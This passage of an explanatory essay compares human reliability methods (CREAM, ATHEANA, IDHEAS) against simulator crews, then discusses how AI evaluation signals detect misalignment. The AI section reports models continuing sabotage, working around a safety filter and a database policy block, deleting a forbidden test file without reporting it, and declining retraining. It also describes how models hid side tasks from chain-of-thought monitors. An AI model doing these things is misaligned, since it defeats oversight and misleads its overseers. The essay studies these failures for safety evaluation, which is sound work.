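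For each combination, they then calculated the probabilities of all 13 failures in the extended version. On average, about 70% of the 13 fell inside the basic version's interval, and all 13 did in fewer than 1% of combinations. Nearly 10% of all the calculated probabilities exceeded 1 and had to be capped.

Redrawing the diagram of control modes could not fix this. The most likely observation failure has a nominal probability 70 times that of the least likely, and the conditions multiply both by the same amount, so the ratio stays at 70 unless one probability reaches the limit of 1. The scrambled interval covers only a factor of 10 and the opportunistic one a factor of 50. Interpretation has a similar problem when conditions are favourable. Even with the best score on every condition, which gives a total weight of 0.1, the chance of a faulty diagnosis is 2%, twice the upper limit for strategic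 control.

Bedford and Bayley concluded that analysts should regard the basic and extended versions as two different methods, rather than treat the basic one as a simplification of the other. They proposed a new screening formula that uses the mental function and the number of improving conditions minus the number of reducing ones. Its typical interval is less than half as wide as the basic version's. For an interpretation failure by the 1979 crew, as first scored, it gives 0.22 to 1, a range that includes the results for all three interpretation failures. The new formula therefore agrees better with the extended version, but this does not show that either matches the error rates of real crews.

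They also found that the conditions affect interpretation much less than the other functions. From the best scores to the worst, the total weight rises by a factor of 2,400 for interpretation and 93,750 for execution. CREAM therefore distinguishes good from bad conditions more sharply for operating a control than for understanding a plant, although Hollnagel designed it for work that increasingly consists of thinking. Bedford and Bayley recommended looking for further conditions that affect interpretation. Three Mile Island suggests including whether the instruments measure what people think they measure.

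### Where the numbers come from

Hollnagel took the nominal probabilities from various earlier sources, including the THERP handbook, and based the weights on expert judgment and on older methods, especially HEART. Reer objects that Hollnagel did not document how he got from these sources to his own values, so nobody can reproduce them. It is also uncertain whether THERP's figures, many of them for tasks such as reading displays, apply to decisions.

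The 0.2 probability of a faulty diagnosis matters most here, and Reer singles it out. If every condition has a weight of 1, a faulty diagnosis is 20 times as likely as a decision error, which has a probability of 0.01, and the method includes no explanation for the difference. This value might be right for a confusing accident but far too high for a familiar fault. An analyst who doesn't know what situations it came from cannot tell whether it already includes some of the difficulty that the weights then add again.

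Hollnagel offered the numbers as first approximations to demonstrate the method, but later users have treated them as data and have not always copied or combined them in the same way. Bedford and Bayley's figures imply that the three observation failures range from 0.001 to 0.07, whereas Jiang and colleagues list two of the three at 0.007, so at least one of the two studies departs from the original table. Jiang and colleagues also average the nine weights instead of multiplying them. For the 1979 crew's diagnosis, the average is about 1.7 and the product is 24.

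### General conditions and deceptive scenarios

CREAM and ATHEANA analysts would both notice the poor control panel at Three Mile Island. A CREAM analyst would score it "inappropriate", which would also be the right score for a panel with illegible labels. But an ATHEANA analyst has to work out which accident would make the panel misleading and what it would lead the crew to believe.

Reer reports an example from the 2000 ATHEANA manual that resembles the events of 1979. The disc inside a relief valve breaks off its stem and lodges where it does not block the flow, so the valve leaks while the panel shows it closed. The analysts estimated the probability of this context at 0.0001 to 0.001, and the probability that the crew would then wrongly stop injection at 0.1. CREAM has no input for a broken valve disc. Its user rates the conditions once, for the ordinary course of the accident, and gets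 one result that covers the accident both with and without the misleading indication.

CREAM also tends to treat a failure of thinking as an omission. An operator who looks at the wrong gauge may do something worse than one who looks at no gauge, but the method does not trace the consequences that far. At Three Mile Island, the harm came from what the crew did because of their diagnosis.

But an analyst who rates conditions in general doesn't have to foresee the scenario that matters, which an ATHEANA team can miss. A CREAM analyst who recognized in 1978 that the alarms, panel, procedures and training were all poor would have marked the control room as dangerous without thinking of relief valves. Reer also credits CREAM with clear rules for deriving a control mode from the ratings, which should help analysts who agree on the ratings reach the same result.

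Later researchers kept the general ratings but allowed for uncertainty about how good the conditions were. *A probabilistic approach for determining the control mode in CREAM* (Kim, Seong and Hollnagel, 2006) replaced the fixed diagram with a Bayesian network, which calculates the probability of each control mode. Wu and colleagues used a similar network for 13 jobs at a Chinese steelworks, based on ratings by four experts. For the transport of molten iron, it gave a 90.5% probability of tactical control, 8.9% of strategic and 0.6% of opportunistic, from which they calculated an error probability of 0.0043. These networks still do not identify the unusual accident in which adequate conditions become misleading.

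### Hollnagel's change of mind

Hollnagel had challenged the concept of human error as early as 1983, in a position paper for a NATO conference, and he kept doing so after publishing CREAM. *The Emperor's New Clothes* (Hollnagel and Amalberti, 2001) advised people to avoid the term "human error" and to study how human performance varies and how people keep control of it. *Failures without errors* (Fujita and Hollnagel, 2004) argued that accidents result more often from working conditions than from people, and that individual human errors are therefore the wrong unit of analysis. Hollnagel still wanted to quantify the effect of context, and the 2004 paper offered an improvement to the basic version of CREAM.

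By 2012, Hollnagel had called CREAM obsolete in a note added to his introduction, writing that it "was a good idea at the time, but isn't any longer." He objected that it concentrates on how actions fail instead of how performance varies, singles out the human as one component of the system, and indirectly supports the notion of "error", which he considered theoretically empty. He attributed talk of the "reliability" of mental processes to the thinking behind probabilistic risk assessment. He had come to prefer another of his methods, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which models how ordinary variations in different parts of a system combine.

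The Three Mile Island crew's actions illustrate his point about variability. Keeping the pressurizer from filling was normal, competent practice that protected the plant on almost all other days, and calling it an error does not explain why it did so much harm on March 28. But his argument is mostly conceptual and does not show that CREAM's probabilities are wrong. Someone deciding whether to spend money on a better panel still needs to estimate how often crews will be misled.

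CREAM's classification of causes can be useful without any probabilities. Baxter (2000), in *State Misinterpretation in Flight Crew Behaviour*, adapted it to work backwards through incident reports that pilots had filed with NASA, looking for cases in which the crew had misread the state of the flight. The two main patterns were crews missing an observation because a competing task had distracted them, and communication breaking down between the crew and air traffic control. Baxter concluded that crews could have prevented most of the incidents by managing their tasks better.

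Engineers nevertheless still use CREAM to calculate probabilities. *Flight safety assessment based on a modified human error risk quantification approach*, published 12 years after Hollnagel's note, applies a simplified version to pilots approaching a runway.

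## How the methods' predictions compare with real crews

The dispute over the Surry trial left two estimates that differed by a factor of 600, and changing two debatable scores in CREAM changed a result tenfold. Only evidence from crews can show which estimates are closer to the truth. The International HRA Empirical Study, which ran from 2007 to 2011, was the first large attempt to collect such evidence. Analysts predicted how crews would cope with simulated accidents, and researchers compared the predictions with what the crews did. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) summarizes the results.

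### Fourteen crews at Halden

The crews worked in a full-scope reactor simulator at Halden in Norway. All 14 crews were made up of licensed operators from one two-reactor plant. Each crew had three members, fewer than at their own plant, and used computer screens instead of their usual panels. Thirteen teams from regulators, industry and research institutes produced 14 analyses, because a Czech team applied two methods. The teams worked from descriptions of the accidents, the procedures and the crews' training, but could not visit the plant or interview the operators. The staff who analyzed the crews' recordings did not see the predictions.

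In the first accident, a tube breaks inside a steam generator and radioactive water leaks from the primary circuit into the secondary circuit. The crew must find the damaged steam generator, isolate it, cool the primary circuit and lower its pressure, and then stop emergency injection. In the simple version, radiation alarms point to the leak. In the complex version, a steam pipe breaks at the same moment and the radiation readings fail.

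The second accident is a total loss of feedwater, which the crew must eventually handle by feed and bleed. In the complex version, two of the three gauges for the water level in the steam generators stick at a false reading. Simulator problems left only ten usable runs of this accident.

Liao, Forester and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, give the number of crews that failed at each task:

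| Task | Simple version | Complex version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find and isolate the damaged steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the primary circuit | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower its pressure | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Stop emergency injection | 0 of 14 | not tested |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve that reads "open" | not tested | 0 of 7 |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve that reads "closed" | not tested | 7 of 7 |
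| Start feed and bleed before the steam generators run dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Having missed that, start it within the next 25 minutes | no crew needed to | 0 of 7 |

Most of these failures were missed time limits, and the limits were often stricter than those in a real risk assessment. In the complex tube rupture, every crew found the damaged steam generator, taking between 20 and 45 minutes. Seven failed because they exceeded the researchers' 25-minute limit, which was based on what the crews' trainers expected. With a 30-minute limit, only three would have failed.

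### The relief valve that read "closed"

The relief valve test comes closest to an experiment on the Three Mile Island valve light. In the complex tube rupture scenario, crews opened the valve to lower the pressure and then tried to close it, but it stuck slightly open and leaked at about 6% of its full flow. The panel showed the valve as open to seven crews and as closed to the other seven. Each crew had five minutes to order the block valve closed.

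*International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011) lists the times crews took to close the block valve. The seven crews whose indicator showed "open" took 50 seconds on average, and the slowest took just under three minutes. Of the seven whose indicator showed "closed", the fastest took almost six minutes, three took between 18 and 33 minutes, and three never closed the valve. If the indicator had made no difference, a random split would have put the seven slowest crews in the "closed" group once in 3,432 times.

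Trusting the indicator was reasonable at first. Emergency injection was still running, so for nearly all the crews the pressure was rising or steady despite the leak, much as it would have been with the valve shut. The drain tank alarm did not help because it sounds whenever a crew uses the relief valve, and by then it had cleared. The crews could have checked the tank's pressure and level, but the procedure did not prompt this, and its next step was to stop injection. Once they did, the pressure fell and the signs of a leak became clearer. The crews had turned off the injection pumps while coolant was escaping through the relief valve, as the Three Mile Island crew did in 1979, though for a different reason.

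The crews' behavior after the five minutes is better evidence about fixation. Three crews realized fairly early that the primary circuit was leaking, but two of them never closed the block valve and the third took 23 minutes to close it. Two others first blamed the second circuit and found the leak after they turned their attention to the drain tank. One crew followed the procedures literally, lost track of the overall situation and never closed the valve. In the fastest crew, the reactor operator gave the order without telling his colleagues, and he and the supervisor then disagreed about what the pressure meant.

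The comparison with Three Mile Island is imperfect. The Halden indicator gave the wrong valve position, whereas the 1979 light correctly showed a signal that the crew mistook for the position. The Halden leak was also much smaller, and its crews had better procedures. But the "open" group is good evidence of how a light wired to the valve itself might have helped in 1979. These crews had trained to close the block valve if the relief valve did not shut promptly, and all seven did so when the indicator was correct.

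### Succeeding for the wrong reason

In the complex loss of feedwater, the procedure required crews to start feed and bleed when the level gauges on two of the three steam generators read below 12%. Two gauges had stuck above 12%, so a crew that followed this instruction literally would never start. The procedure also gave a second trigger, high pressure in the primary circuit.

The table counts three of the ten crews as successes because they started in time, but two of them had accidentally driven the pressure up and set off the second trigger. Only one crew worked out that the gauges were wrong. It did so in time, but it had extra time because it was slow at another task. An expert who rated the crews from 1 to 5 gave it a 1 because it waited too long after making the diagnosis.

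The other seven crews failed to use the evidence, for different reasons. Three read the level gauges from moment to moment without displaying the trend, which would have shown that two steam generators had stopped emptying for no apparent reason. Two displayed the trend but were too busy trying to restore feedwater to think about it. The last two suspected the gauges but kept working on the feedwater. In one of these crews, the operators had doubts but their supervisor disagreed.

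### How the analysts did

The researchers first ranked the tasks by difficulty, counting near misses and visible struggles as well as failures. They then checked whether each analysis gave the hardest tasks suitably high probabilities of failure, put the tasks in the right order and clearly separated hard from easy. They gave more weight to whether the analysts had foreseen why crews would have trouble, because the failure counts came from so few crews.

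Most analysis teams recognized that shutting off the relief valve that read "closed" and completing the complex search for the damaged steam generator were harder than the other tube-rupture tasks, but many badly underestimated how hard. A Mexican team, for example, estimated a 0.025 probability that a crew would fail to shut off the valve. If this were correct and the crews were independent, all seven crews would fail about once in 160 billion trials.

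The Mexican team used ASEP, a simplified version of THERP, and assumed that diagnosis was over once a crew had entered the right procedure. An NRC team made the same assumption and gave a failure probability of 0.02 for the search that half the crews failed. Roth and colleagues had shown in 1994 that crews keep diagnosing while they follow procedures. Other teams described the difficulties well but still calculated a low probability of failure.

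The analysts made the opposite mistake about the crews that missed the first chance to start feed and bleed. Most analyst teams assumed, as is standard in risk assessment, that a crew that had failed once was more likely to fail again. All seven crews succeeded this time, although one needed 24 of the 25 minutes. If each crew's chance of failing again were 50%, all seven would succeed only once in 128 trials on average. By the second chance, the steam generators were dry and the level trends had become flat lines at different heights, which made the faulty gauges easier to spot. The NRC concluded that all the methods needed to account much better for how one failure affects the next, including the possibility that new information makes a second failure less likely.

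The teams also disagreed widely with one another. Even excluding the highest and lowest estimates for each task, their estimates typically differed by a factor of 30 to 100 for the tube rupture and about 10 for the loss of feedwater. The spread may have been smaller for the loss of feedwater because the teams had learned from seeing some of the tube-rupture results, or only because many of them modelled repeated failures in the same way. No method's estimates were consistently high or low, so a regulator cannot pick one method and assume that its estimates err on the safe side.

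### ATHEANA and CREAM on the same tasks

The ATHEANA team came from the NRC and included two of the method's developers, Susan Cooper and Dennis Bley. The team's accounts of how crews might fail matched the recordings well for most of the harder tasks. The team also described several failures that no crew committed, but with so few crews observed, this was not necessarily a mistake. Its probabilities for the tube ruptures were mostly a poor fit to the results. After seeing how these crews behaved, the team adjusted its expectations, and its probabilities for the loss of feedwater were very close to the results. The other teams had the same chance to learn, but some did worse the second time.

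This was only a partial test of ATHEANA. The organizers had already chosen the stuck gauges and the leaking valve, and they told every team what the indicator would show, so the results do not establish whether the ATHEANA team would have found the misleading relief valve by itself.

John Forester, another of ATHEANA's developers, was the lead author of the NRC's summary, which might be a reason to discount its praise. But the summary also describes the instructions as diffuse and the probabilities as highly dependent on who sits on the expert panel. One panel member, a former trainer, based estimates on how often they had seen something happen, such as perhaps twice in 1,000 runs, and these estimates closely matched the crews' results. A panel without such a person might have done much worse.

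The CREAM team used the extended version and selected the same three failures for every task: interpreting the symptoms too late, planning wrongly after too little diagnosis, and acting too late. The probabilities for most tasks were therefore very similar and did little to separate tasks that crews found easy from those they failed. For a relief valve whose indicator falsely reads "closed", one might expect an analyst to choose "faulty diagnosis", which has a much higher nominal probability.

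The team also counted every failure for each task, instead of choosing one dominant failure as usual, because it considered the standard results unrealistically low. The NRC's reviewers noted that more than half of CREAM's weights equal 1, which means that much of what an analyst learns about working conditions does not affect the final number. They thought the list of mental failures was useful for anticipating errors that other methods might miss, but did not think the many extra steps produced a richer analysis than simpler methods.

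### What a few crews can show

Fourteen crews are a large group for a simulator study but a small one for measuring rare events. If a task defeats one crew in 20, there is still a 49% chance that 14 crews will all succeed. The researchers therefore reported a range of plausible failure probabilities for each task. For the loss of feedwater they began with a standard, deliberately uninformative prior, under which the average estimate after k failures in n runs is

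(k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

With no failures in 14 runs, the estimated failure probability is about 3%, with a 90% range from 0.01% to 13%. Analysts' estimates for an easy task can therefore differ a thousandfold and all be consistent with the data. To show with 95% confidence that a failure probability is below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, which means each Halden crew would have to repeat the accident more than 200 times without learning from it.

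Small samples are much better at revealing common failures and large differences. The same calculation gives a range of 77% to almost 100% for the probability that a crew misses the five-minute limit when the indicator reads "closed", and almost 0 to 23% when it reads "open". These ranges are far apart, but they apply to one simulated plant and one kind of leak. The first range also gives the probability of failure only once the indicator is wrong. Estimating how often a valve leaks while its indicator reads "closed" requires equipment records.

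Simulators can help estimate the probability of an error in a given context, a term in ATHEANA's formula, if the context is misleading enough that a good share of crews make the error. They are of little use for errors that remain rare even in the context most likely to cause them.

### Several teams using one method

In the Halden study, nearly every method had only one team using it, so a poor prediction might have come from the method or the team. The NRC organized a follow-up study on a US plant's simulator to address such limitations. Nine teams used four methods, with two or three teams for each. The methods included ATHEANA but not CREAM.

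Only four crews took part. During a loss of feedwater, one pump showed full flow, but an open valve diverted the water before it reached the steam generators. Nothing in the control room showed the valve's position. All four crews still started feed and bleed within the 45 minutes allowed. Although the flow reading was false, the level gauges, unlike those at Halden, correctly showed the steam generator levels falling, and the procedure used those levels as the trigger.

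The crews did worse when a tube then broke in the first steam generator they restored water to. The incoming water could hide the leak, and at first there was no radiation reading to reveal it. Three of the four crews failed to control the leak in time. In another accident, many alarms from an unrelated electrical fault distracted the crews from a loss of cooling to the seals of the main pumps, and all four failed to protect the seals.

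Liao and colleagues found that teams using ATHEANA, ASEP or a decision-tree method agreed somewhat better with one another than teams using SPAR-H, which multiplies a basic probability by weights for working conditions. This is mildly encouraging for ATHEANA, whose reviewers had feared that two teams would get different answers, but two or three teams per method are too few for a firm conclusion.

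Analysts' choices clearly contributed to the differences. All nine teams correctly identified an ordinary tube rupture as the easiest task, yet the highest probability of failure they gave it was about 1,000 times the lowest. Of the three teams using decision trees, two left out the chance that the crew would correct its own mistakes, which made their probabilities higher than the third team's. A misunderstanding of one task's definition caused another discrepancy. The teams agreed especially well about a task that no crew faced, so nobody could check those predictions.

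### IDHEAS

No method did best across all the Halden tasks. Methods that rate working conditions tended to be better at predicting trouble in carrying out actions, while methods that build a story of how a crew might fail, such as ATHEANA, were better at predicting trouble in assessment and decisions. The NRC concluded that a new method should combine the search for such stories with a more structured calculation. It developed one, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), with the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research organization. *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) sets out the general approach. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022), by the same three authors, presents a version for calculating probabilities.

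IDHEAS-ECA separates two ways to fail. The crew may run out of time, with probability Pt, or may detect, understand, decide or act wrongly even with enough time, with probability Pc. The total is

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − Pt) × (1 − Pc)

Extra time lowers Pt but does not by itself lower Pc. This distinction corrects the main weakness of the old time-reliability curves. If Pt is 0.2 and Pc is 0.3, the total is 0.44, and unlimited time reduces it only to 0.3. Analysts can then allow separately for the chance that the crew discovers its mistake. The NRC has also been developing a separate part of IDHEAS to cover how one failure affects the next, which the Halden results had shown to be a weak point.

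The method accounts for misleading information through a factor called "information availability and reliability". This factor, the crew's familiarity with the scenario and the complexity of the task together set the starting probability of a failure, which the other factors then adjust. A false indicator can therefore directly raise the calculated chance that a crew misunderstands the plant, whereas a bad control panel has no such direct effect in CREAM.

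With IDHEAS-ECA, as with CREAM, analysts still have to realize on their own that an indicator could be wrong before they can rate it as unreliable. They also have to judge how much harm the false reading will do. At Halden, the analysis teams knew that the relief valve would leak while its indicator read "closed", and many of them still expected most crews to catch the leak within five minutes.

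## What AI evaluation signals measure and how well people read them

The Halden researchers could tell which crews had misdiagnosed the plant because they had created the leak themselves, but developers of AI models do not know in advance whether a model is misaligned. They can observe its behavior in tests, its written reasoning, its answers to questions and the activity inside its network, though a misaligned model can produce much the same indications as a sound one.

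### Behavioural tests

In a behavioural test, evaluators put the model in a situation and record what it does. Anthropic's broadest test is an automated audit, in which an AI investigator plays the users, sets up tools and files, and can rewind a conversation to try a different approach. Another AI model reads the transcripts and scores them for several dozen kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving users. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, a safety report Anthropic published with the model in July 2026, describes about 3,200 such sessions based on roughly 1,600 scenarios.

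Anthropic notes that the scores depend on the mix of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models. Opus 5 scored better than its predecessors, which is encouraging but does not give a probability that it is misaligned.

A misaligned model could pass because it seldom misbehaves. If it took a harmful action once in 10,000 sessions, 3,200 independent sessions would miss it 73% of the time. To test whether models could deliberately take an action at a low rate, Anthropic told several of them to take a harmless one 1% of the time and ran each setting 4,000 times. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports that this model never took the action when it had to devise its own method of choosing at random, and took it 18 times when the prompt supplied a method. Deliberately acting at a low rate therefore still seems hard for models, but misbehaviour can also be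 rare because few situations trigger it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether Claude Mythos 5 would sabotage safety research. Mythos 5 is the same model as Claude Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for the pair includes the results. When AISI gave Mythos 5 safety research to do, the model never sabotaged it. When AISI inserted a history in which the model had already begun sabotaging the research, it continued in 14% of runs, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for two Opus models. The ordinary test had not revealed this behavior, but AISI was unsure what the result implied because the model may never face such a history in real use.

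Graders also miss things. AISI checked one of its automated cheating detectors against examples people had found by hand, but still treats the detector's counts as lower bounds.

### The chain of thought

Most advanced models write out a chain of thought before they act or answer, and a monitor, usually another language model, checks it for signs of misbehaviour. The chain of thought is text the model produces on the way to its answer, and it can leave out steps that took place only inside the network. People nevertheless tend to take it as the model's reasons.

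In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed several ways for OpenAI and others to measure how much the text reveals. One method uses questions with only a few known solution paths and checks whether the text mentions a path that leads to the right answer. On tests of this kind, Anthropic found Mythos 5 about as easy to monitor as its other recent models.

Models can also leave things out of their reasoning when asked. OpenAI had earlier found them surprisingly bad at following instructions about what their reasoning should contain, and welcomed this as a sign that they might not be able to hide anything from a monitor. In AISI's June tests, however, Mythos 5 followed such instructions 64% of the time and Mythos Preview 78%, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5's score depended heavily on the prompt's wording, so a low score may only mean that the evaluators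 have not found the right wording.

Anthropic saw the practical effect when it told Mythos 5 to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. With an ordinary prompt, the model almost never succeeded. With an optimized prompt, it succeeded in 9.2% of attempts, mainly because it stopped mentioning the side task in its reasoning. The rate was 14.4% when the monitor could not see the reasoning, so access to the reasoning prevented only about a third of these successes.

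A sound model would be expected to produce an innocent-looking chain of thought, but so would a misaligned one that can plan without writing the plan down or can leave out incriminating details. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. Training can make this worse by rewarding text that looks innocent. Anthropic disclosed that technical errors had exposed the reasoning to this kind of pressure in a small fraction of Mythos 5's training episodes.

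### Follow-up questions

Evaluators can also question the model afterwards. Anthropic added a turn to the end of each audit transcript asking Mythos 5 to rate, from 0 to 1, how likely the conversation was to have been a synthetic test. Anthropic asked three times and averaged the answers. AISI instead showed models pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one a synthetic copy, and asked which was which.

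These questions measure what a model can work out when asked. Anthropic points out that a model may conclude it was in a test only because someone prompted it to think carefully about it. The answers also depend on how evaluators ask. AISI used better prompts in July than in June, and the same model, Mythos Preview, improved from 72% to 84% accuracy on the pairs.

When asked about its motives, a misaligned model that wants to avoid retraining has every reason to give the same answer as an aligned model. A reassuring answer therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which makes it weak evidence of alignment. Even an honest model may not know why it acted. Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against its internal states.

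### Interpretability readings

A language model processes each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called an activation. Interpretability researchers use activations to try to infer what the model represents, whether or not it appears in the model's output.

A probe looks for one concept. To build a simple one, researchers record activations on prompts that describe a test and on similar prompts that do not, and subtract one average from the other:

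v = average activation (test) − average activation (no test)

They then measure how far a new activation points in the direction v. For Mythos 5, Anthropic scored 300 tokens from each transcript on three probes and took the highest score from each probe. It converted these scores to standard deviations from the average for real use, then averaged the three.

The direction v captures everything that differs between the two sets of prompts, not just the concept the researchers intended. One of Anthropic's probes compares an AI undergoing testing with an AI having a conversation. Aranguri and Bloom found that moving a model along this direction may also make it more conversational and friendly, and Anthropic's own experiments supported this. So a high reading could come from the tone of an exchange.

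A sparse autoencoder covers many concepts at once. It breaks each activation down into a small number of active "features" from a large learned set, and researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. If the autoencoder has not learned a feature for some concept, the lack of one among the active features is not evidence that the concept is absent from the activation.

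In a natural language autoencoder, one component, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The descriptions are appealing because they are easy to read, but that also makes them risky. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can invent details, and gives more weight to a concept when it appears at many tokens. Even a correct description shows only that the model associates its situation with the concept. In one audit, an investigator asked Mythos 5 to consent to retraining. The model calmly declined and said it would not sabotage anything, while the verbalizer produced "weighing sabotage to avoid its own dissolution of awareness." A model planning sabotage might produce that description, but so might a well-behaved model in a conversation about resisting its developer. Anthropic found no sabotage in the model's behaviour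 and advised against treating the description as the model's real attitude.

Steering goes further and changes the activations. To suppress a representation, researchers subtract a small multiple of its direction at every token:

new activation = old activation − α × v

If behaviour changes, the representation probably affects it, and the change is stronger evidence of this than a correlation would be. But any disturbance of the network might have the same effect, so Anthropic also steers with irrelevant directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

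In a transcript where Mythos Preview searched for passwords it was not supposed to have, suppressing a feature for unsafe and risky code stopped the search. Surprisingly, strengthening the feature also stopped it, because the model then recognized the danger and refused. A researcher who only suppressed the feature might have concluded that it caused the search, while one who only strengthened it might have thought it was a safeguard.

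### What a clean result is worth if the model recognizes the test

In one audit of Mythos 5, a simulated pharmacy system was about to dispense a blood thinner at ten times the normal dose. The model called this "a classic agentic safety test", worked out what the test was probably scoring and decided to report the problem without intervening. That may have been the right decision, but the transcript does not show what the model would have done if it had believed the patient was real.

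Some invented numbers illustrate the effect on a clean result. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is misaligned. A sound model always passes a certain test. A misaligned one fails it 80% of the time, unless it recognizes the test, in which case it passes. If it recognizes a share r of such tests, then

P(pass | misaligned) = 1 − 0.8 × (1 − r)

| Share of tests recognized | Likelihood ratio of a pass, misaligned versus sound | Probability of misalignment after a pass |
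| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 4.8% |

In the last row, passing the test hardly changes the probability that the model is misaligned. Running more tests may not help either, because a model that can recognize one test is likely to keep that ability and recognize the others. If a misaligned model has a 50% chance of recognizing every test of a certain design, no number of passes on those tests can bring the ratio below 0.5 or the probability of misalignment below about 2.6%.

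The 2026 system cards contain several measurements of evaluation awareness. The columns are not directly comparable, and guessing would give 50% in the last column.

| Model | Mentioned a possible test unasked | Signs in internal activity | Told real transcripts from synthetic copies when asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Minority of the 7.6% of audit turns that showed awareness | Most of that 7.6%; about 0.3% of turns in real use | 72% in June, 84% with July's prompts |
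| Claude Mythos 5 (Fable 5) | 0% and 1.3% of runs in two AISI tests | High rates across the audit | 84% in June, 88% with July's prompts |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.8% and 2.8% of runs in the same kinds of test | Reasoning about a grader was a leading theme in flagged transcripts | 95% with July's prompts |

The Mythos Preview figures come from verbalizer descriptions taken at the start of the model's turns in audit conversations that did not openly discuss evaluation. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. About 29% of the conversations contained at least one unstated sign, so the rate per turn understates how many conversations were affected.

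In real use, only seven of roughly 2,700 turns showed awareness, and the model never mentioned it. Signs of awareness were almost 30 times as common in the audit as in real use. Subject matter may explain some of the difference, because the real conversations were all coding sessions, while the audit included darknet markets and suicidal users.

AISI attributes the low rates of stated test awareness mainly to new methods for making its scenarios realistic. Yet those methods hardly affected the models' ability to identify the scenarios as tests when asked. The scenarios may have become convincing, or the models may still recognize them as tests without mentioning it.

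Petri, an open-source version of this kind of audit, provides rates of stated test awareness for other developers' models. AISI and the non-profit Meridian Labs ran the same 173 scenarios on models from several companies. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 mentioned testing somewhat more than usual, as other recent Claude models did. The clearest published figures for OpenAI's models concern unwritten reasoning rather than awareness of tests. AISI found that, without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes.

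Evaluation awareness matters only if it changes behaviour, and the steering experiments suggest that it has a small effect. When Anthropic suppressed three directions related to evaluation awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more, mostly by helping with misuse. It still behaved better than two earlier Claude models did without steering, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. For Mythos 5, only one of three directions clearly had both effects. Some irrelevant directions changed the misbehaviour score by a similar amount, so part of the increase may have come from disturbing the network rather than reducing awareness. If the directions capture the relevant awareness, these results make it less likely that the clean audits concealed severe misbehaviour.

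Evaluation awareness can also make a sound model look bad. Lindner and colleagues found that some Gemini models recognized they were being tested for a particular misaligned action and took it on purpose. Someone who allows for evaluation awareness only when results are clean will therefore mistake some sound models for misaligned ones.

### When the signals disagree

Anthropic compared its measures of Mythos 5's evaluation awareness. Each could distinguish audits from real use and rose as scenarios looked more suspicious, but the correlations between them were small. The measures differed most on audits built from real coding sessions. The probes indicated that the model reacted to these much as it did to real work, while the verbalizer and the follow-up ratings indicated that it was markedly more aware of being tested.

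At Fort Calhoun, the gauges that disagreed were all meant to measure pressure, so at least one was wrong. Anthropic's measures of evaluation awareness may disagree because they are noisy or because they correctly measure different things under the same name, so Anthropic cannot conclude that any of them is wrong. An audit team that wants to call its scenarios realistic could cite the probes, and a critic who disagrees could cite the verbalizer.

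The same problem arises with single incidents. During a coding task, a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed with the filter in writing, then planned to leave a place in the script where the user could add the setting. As it wrote this plan, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, but the verbalizer's descriptions suggested the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic reconciled the features with the descriptions by supposing that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. This is plausible, but a model that knew it was doing wrong and was constructing an excuse could produce the same readings.

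In another case, Mythos Preview deleted a test file it had been told not to modify and did not mention the deletion in its report. The verbalizer found reasoning about a grader at roughly 10% of tokens, but the sparse autoencoder showed no sign of it. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer because the descriptions were so frequent, and suggested that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the concept. Later work on a version of Mythos 5 gave this explanation some support, though on its own it could easily have been an excuse for discarding an unwelcome reading. In that work, probes built separately from the verbalizer gave higher readings on the transcripts in which the verbalizer had found grader awareness, while the sparse autoencoders missed it again.

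A policy block stopped Opus 5 from deleting rows in a live database. In its written reasoning, the model considered using a workaround or handing the job back to the user, and it chose the workaround. A verbalizer reading from just before it acted suggested that the model believed the user had approved this, though nobody had. If the reading is right, the model made a dangerous factual mistake. If the reading is wrong, the model may have knowingly defied the block. The two explanations call for different retraining, but the deleted rows are consistent with both.

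Different evaluators can also disagree. In Anthropic's audit, Mythos 5 mentioned more often than Opus 5 that it was being tested, but in AISI's unprompted tests Opus 5 mentioned this more often. AISI also judged Mythos 5 better than Mythos Preview at completing harmful side tasks undetected, while Anthropic judged it worse. Anthropic attributes the second disagreement to differences in the tasks and monitors, which is probably right, so neither result can be assumed to hold for a third set of tasks.

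Many of these readings come from Claude models, which act as investigators, score the audits, grade the verbalizer's descriptions and sort the suspicious transcripts, while people review a selection. If related models share a blind spot, several apparently separate checks could miss the same problem. The Petri comparison reduces this risk by averaging the scores of judges from three companies.

### How reliable the readings are in December 2026

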